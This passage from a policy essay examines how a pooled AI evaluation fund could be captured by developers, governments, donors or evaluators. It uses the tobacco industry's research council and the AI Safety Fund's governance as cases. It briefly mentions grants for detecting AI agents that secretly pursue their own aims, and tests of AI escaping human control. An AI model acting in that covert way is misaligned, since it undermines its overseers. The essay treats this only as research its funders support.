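A developer could also challenge the levy, an assignment or a report in court. Developer A could spend $10 million a year on lawyers, which is 0.05 per cent of its $20 billion turnover. The fund would need a sixth of its budget to match that. It might drop a difficult test to settle the case, and the public would know only that the lawsuit had ended.

The law could make developers pay the levy before disputing it, and set short deadlines for challenges. It could also protect reports written in good faith from claims for damages. American courts give similar protection to FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, when it acts as a regulator. The fund should publish the terms of every settlement so that outsiders can see whether it agreed to drop a test.

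These rules would also hinder developers with valid complaints. Protection from damages could shield a careless evaluator, so developers would need a quick way to get errors corrected. No statute could prevent constitutional challenges like those against the PCAOB and the American telecoms fund. A legal reserve would help the fund survive them, but it would leave less money for evaluations.

### How the tobacco industry used an honest research programme

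Instead of blocking an evaluation, a developer could persuade the fund to ask a question whose answer wouldn't hurt the developer. The tobacco industry showed that a research body can produce substantial science while its agenda serves the companies that pay for it.

In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The body they created for this purpose took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

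The council seemed to protect its researchers from its funders. A board of respected scientists reviewed applications under a director, Clarence Cook Little, who had run a leading cancer charity. Grantees could publish their results. Over four decades the council gave more than $280 million to over 1,000 researchers.

Much of this money paid for basic research on the biology of cancer and other diseases, including the role of genes and viruses, instead of studies of what cigarettes do to smokers. Even excellent research could help the companies, which cited it as evidence that they took the question of smoking's harms seriously and that scientists had not settled it. In a survey by Cummings and colleagues (1991), more than 90 per cent of the council's grantees who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The companies did not need to corrupt these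 scientists, because their findings on other questions did the industry no harm.

The industry's lawyers also bypassed the scientific board by choosing "special projects", some of which supported researchers who could later testify for the companies in court. In 1974 Alexander Spears, a research executive at the tobacco company Lorillard, wrote in a memo that the industry had selected its joint research for purposes such as public relations and litigation, not for scientific goals. The companies agreed to close the council as part of their 1998 settlement with most American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking, and that the council had played a part.

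Judged by its public promise, the council comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The promise supplies a standard of public interest, the choice of research departed from that standard, and Spears's memo is evidence of intent. Strictly speaking, though, nobody captured the council, because it had served the companies from the start.

An evaluation fund could repeat this history even if all its reports were accurate. Reviewing each test separately would not reveal bias in which tests the fund chose, so someone outside the fund should review the whole set every year. The reviewer could ask what share of the tests might have produced a result that a levy payer would dislike, and which proposals the fund rejected. Evaluators may propose only the tests they think the fund wants, however, and the review would miss the tests that nobody proposed. The fund should also avoid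 choosing tests merely because they would embarrass a developer.

### Who runs the AI Safety Fund now?

The AI Safety Fund is the closest existing body to a pooled evaluation fund, but it makes research grants and does not assign evaluators to developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023. They and the other donors, which were the Packard and McGovern foundations, Jaan Tallinn and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, committed more than $10 million in total.

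The companies that paid into the AI Safety Fund did not run it at first, but its administrator planned from the beginning to rely on their expertise. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, as administrator, with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said the institute would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies.

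In May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing because of a financial crisis. It blamed a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for American non-profits, and nothing in its account suggests pressure from the firms that pay into the fund. The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund and still manages it directly (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*).

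This brought the fund much closer to the companies. Members pay the fees that finance the Forum, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. In November 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). So all four companies that had paid into the fund were helping to oversee the organisation that ran it.

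When the independent administrator failed, the payers' association was ready to replace it, so control passed to the payers without anyone having to intend capture. A pooled evaluation fund could prevent a similar transfer by naming a successor in its founding documents, minimizing the successor's contact with the payers, and setting aside enough money for a handover.

### What the AI Safety Fund has paid for

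The fund chose its first grantees by invitation. In its second round, it received more than 100 proposals and selected 11, which shared over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, for work on detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Faculty, now part of Accenture, received money for automated tests of biological risk. Several universities also received grants.

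Two of the fund's earlier projects produced biology tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, and Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. A high score on the virology test suggests that a model could help someone do dangerous work, which is awkward for a developer that wants to release it. But developers also benefit from the tests, because their own safety teams can use them.

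One limit on the fund's agenda suits the companies. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the first round paid only for research on deployed versions of models. Two later calls from the AI Safety Fund, its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *AISF AI Agent Evals RFP*, also required projects to focus on frontier models and their deployed versions. This steers research away from unreleased models and from internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

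The rule also has an innocent explanation. Most researchers can access only models already on the market, and a fund that gives one-year grants of up to $600,000 has little power to change that. The rule also dates from when Meridian ran the fund, so the Forum's takeover did not cause it. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* had broader wording that allowed projects on applications and on specialised biological tools.

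According to the cybersecurity call, the fund was independent of its funders, and critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. These terms are useful, but the announcement of the 11 winners mentions only "a rigorous review process" and names no reviewers. Proposals were due in January 2025, Meridian announced its closure in May, and the Forum named the winners in December, so it is unclear which organisation made the final choice.

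No public evidence shows that a company changed or blocked a grant, or tried to, so the case for capture fails Carpenter and Moss's test. But the fund's structure gives the companies that pay for it an opportunity to influence grants. To find out whether they used it, an outsider would need the reviewers' names, scores and conflicts of interest, and a summary of the rejected proposals.

The fund's future grants deserve more attention than its past ones. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks. That is a sensible use for a small balance, but an association of developers will decide what counts as a bottleneck.

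The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are also paying for a separate laboratory study of whether AI helps beginners do advanced biology. A board of biosafety and national security experts must review the results before publication and decide when they come out. This could keep dangerous details private, but it could also delay an embarrassing finding. The fund should ask such a board to explain every delay, and should let it withhold details but not a study's main conclusion.

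Another safeguard is to register a trial in advance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that closely matches the Forum's description. They gave 77 of 153 beginners access to AI models and limited the other 76 to the internet. They also fixed their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used AI. A funder therefore could not have replaced the main question after seeing an unwelcome answer.

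The main result was reassuring for developers, because 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. But Hong and colleagues also reported that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, and that a further analysis suggested a modest benefit, though with wide uncertainty. Registering a study in advance protects findings like these from being left out, but it doesn't stop a funder from choosing a harmless question.

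### Capture by governments, donors and evaluators

Carpenter and Moss wrote about industries, but other groups can also steer a fund toward their own interests. A government might want a reassuring report about a company it regards as a national champion, or an alarming one about a company that has criticised it. It might also want people to use AI more. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created. That is about a fifth of the fund's total, which is now over £27 million. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence how the institute selects projects.

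That arrangement keeps the company from choosing projects, but the government has interests too. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". Research can justify more trust by making AI safer, but if an evaluation fund had to increase trust as well as report dangers, its officials could be tempted to give the public good news.

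Security agencies pose a different problem because they can classify findings that embarrass them or a company they rely on. Nguyen and colleagues warn that secrecy designations expand when nobody has defined them, and that a fund could become a branch of the intelligence services without their usual safeguards. They suggest that a small group with security clearance pass on information about threats, while evaluators write the tests. The fund could also have an independent reviewer with clearance check whether each secret needs protection, though this safeguard is weakened because the government normally decides who gets clearance.

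Donors may have fixed views about which risks matter. Many evaluators already share donors who worry most about catastrophe, and a pooled fund that accepted earmarked gifts would let the same preferences shape its budget. Suppose a foundation offers the example fund $12 million for tests of whether AI could escape human control. If the board had already planned to spend at least that much on these tests, it could accept the gift and move its own money elsewhere. But if it had planned to spend only $2 million, the donor would have changed the fund's priorities.

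The fund could refuse earmarks and limit each donor to, say, 5 per cent of its income. Donors who care about one risk might then give directly to an evaluator, which would leave the fund's agenda intact but make the evaluator more dependent on those donors. Refusing donations altogether would make the fund more reliant on developers.

Evaluators want steady work, so they would benefit if the fund required more tests, longer tests, or qualifications that newcomers lack. Stigler's account fits them at least as well as it fits developers. He also studied occupational licensing, which lets members of a profession keep out competitors. A few established evaluators could defend expensive rules as necessary for safety, and few outsiders would know enough to disagree.

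The fund could end each routine test after three years unless the scientific committee renewed it. Evaluators would then have to show that the test still found something useful. But a test that rarely finds problems may be deterring developers from causing them, so a long record of good results is a weak reason to drop it. Developers would argue for letting the most demanding tests expire.

### Why safeguards can work against each other

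A safeguard usually moves a decision from one group to another. Taking the budget vote away from developers, for example, gives more weight to the remaining board members. The second group may be less dangerous, but it will have its own interests.

| Safeguard | Whose influence it reduces | Whose influence it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory levy that an agency collects | Developers that threaten to leave | The government that controls the agency |
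| No board votes for developers | Developers that want cheap or easy tests | Evaluators and campaigners who want more testing |
| A fixed budget formula | Developers and politicians who want cuts | Evaluators that want steady work |
| A ban on hiring from developers | Developers with friends on the fund's staff | Donors whose grants trained many of the remaining candidates |
| Public money for the scientific committee | Developers that want weak standards | Ministers who want a particular result |
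| Protection of reports from lawsuits | Developers that use courts to intimidate | Evaluators that do careless work |

Which risk is greater depends on the fund's legal form. In a voluntary fund, Developer A's threat to withdraw $21 million would probably matter more than evaluators' wish for steady work. In a fund financed by a compulsory levy in the United States, the President's power over the supervising agency could be the greater problem. A fund should therefore review its safeguards whenever its source of money or its supervisor changes, because a rule that once protected it may now favour the wrong group.

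Opposing interests can also help prevent capture. The Health Effects Institute had sponsors that wanted different things, unlike the Council for Tobacco Research, which answered only to companies with the same goal. Of the groups involved in an evaluation fund, developers have the best reason to expose wasteful tests, and evaluators to expose tests that are too easy. The fund could publish both groups' objections to its draft budget and testing plan before the board votes, without giving either group a vote.
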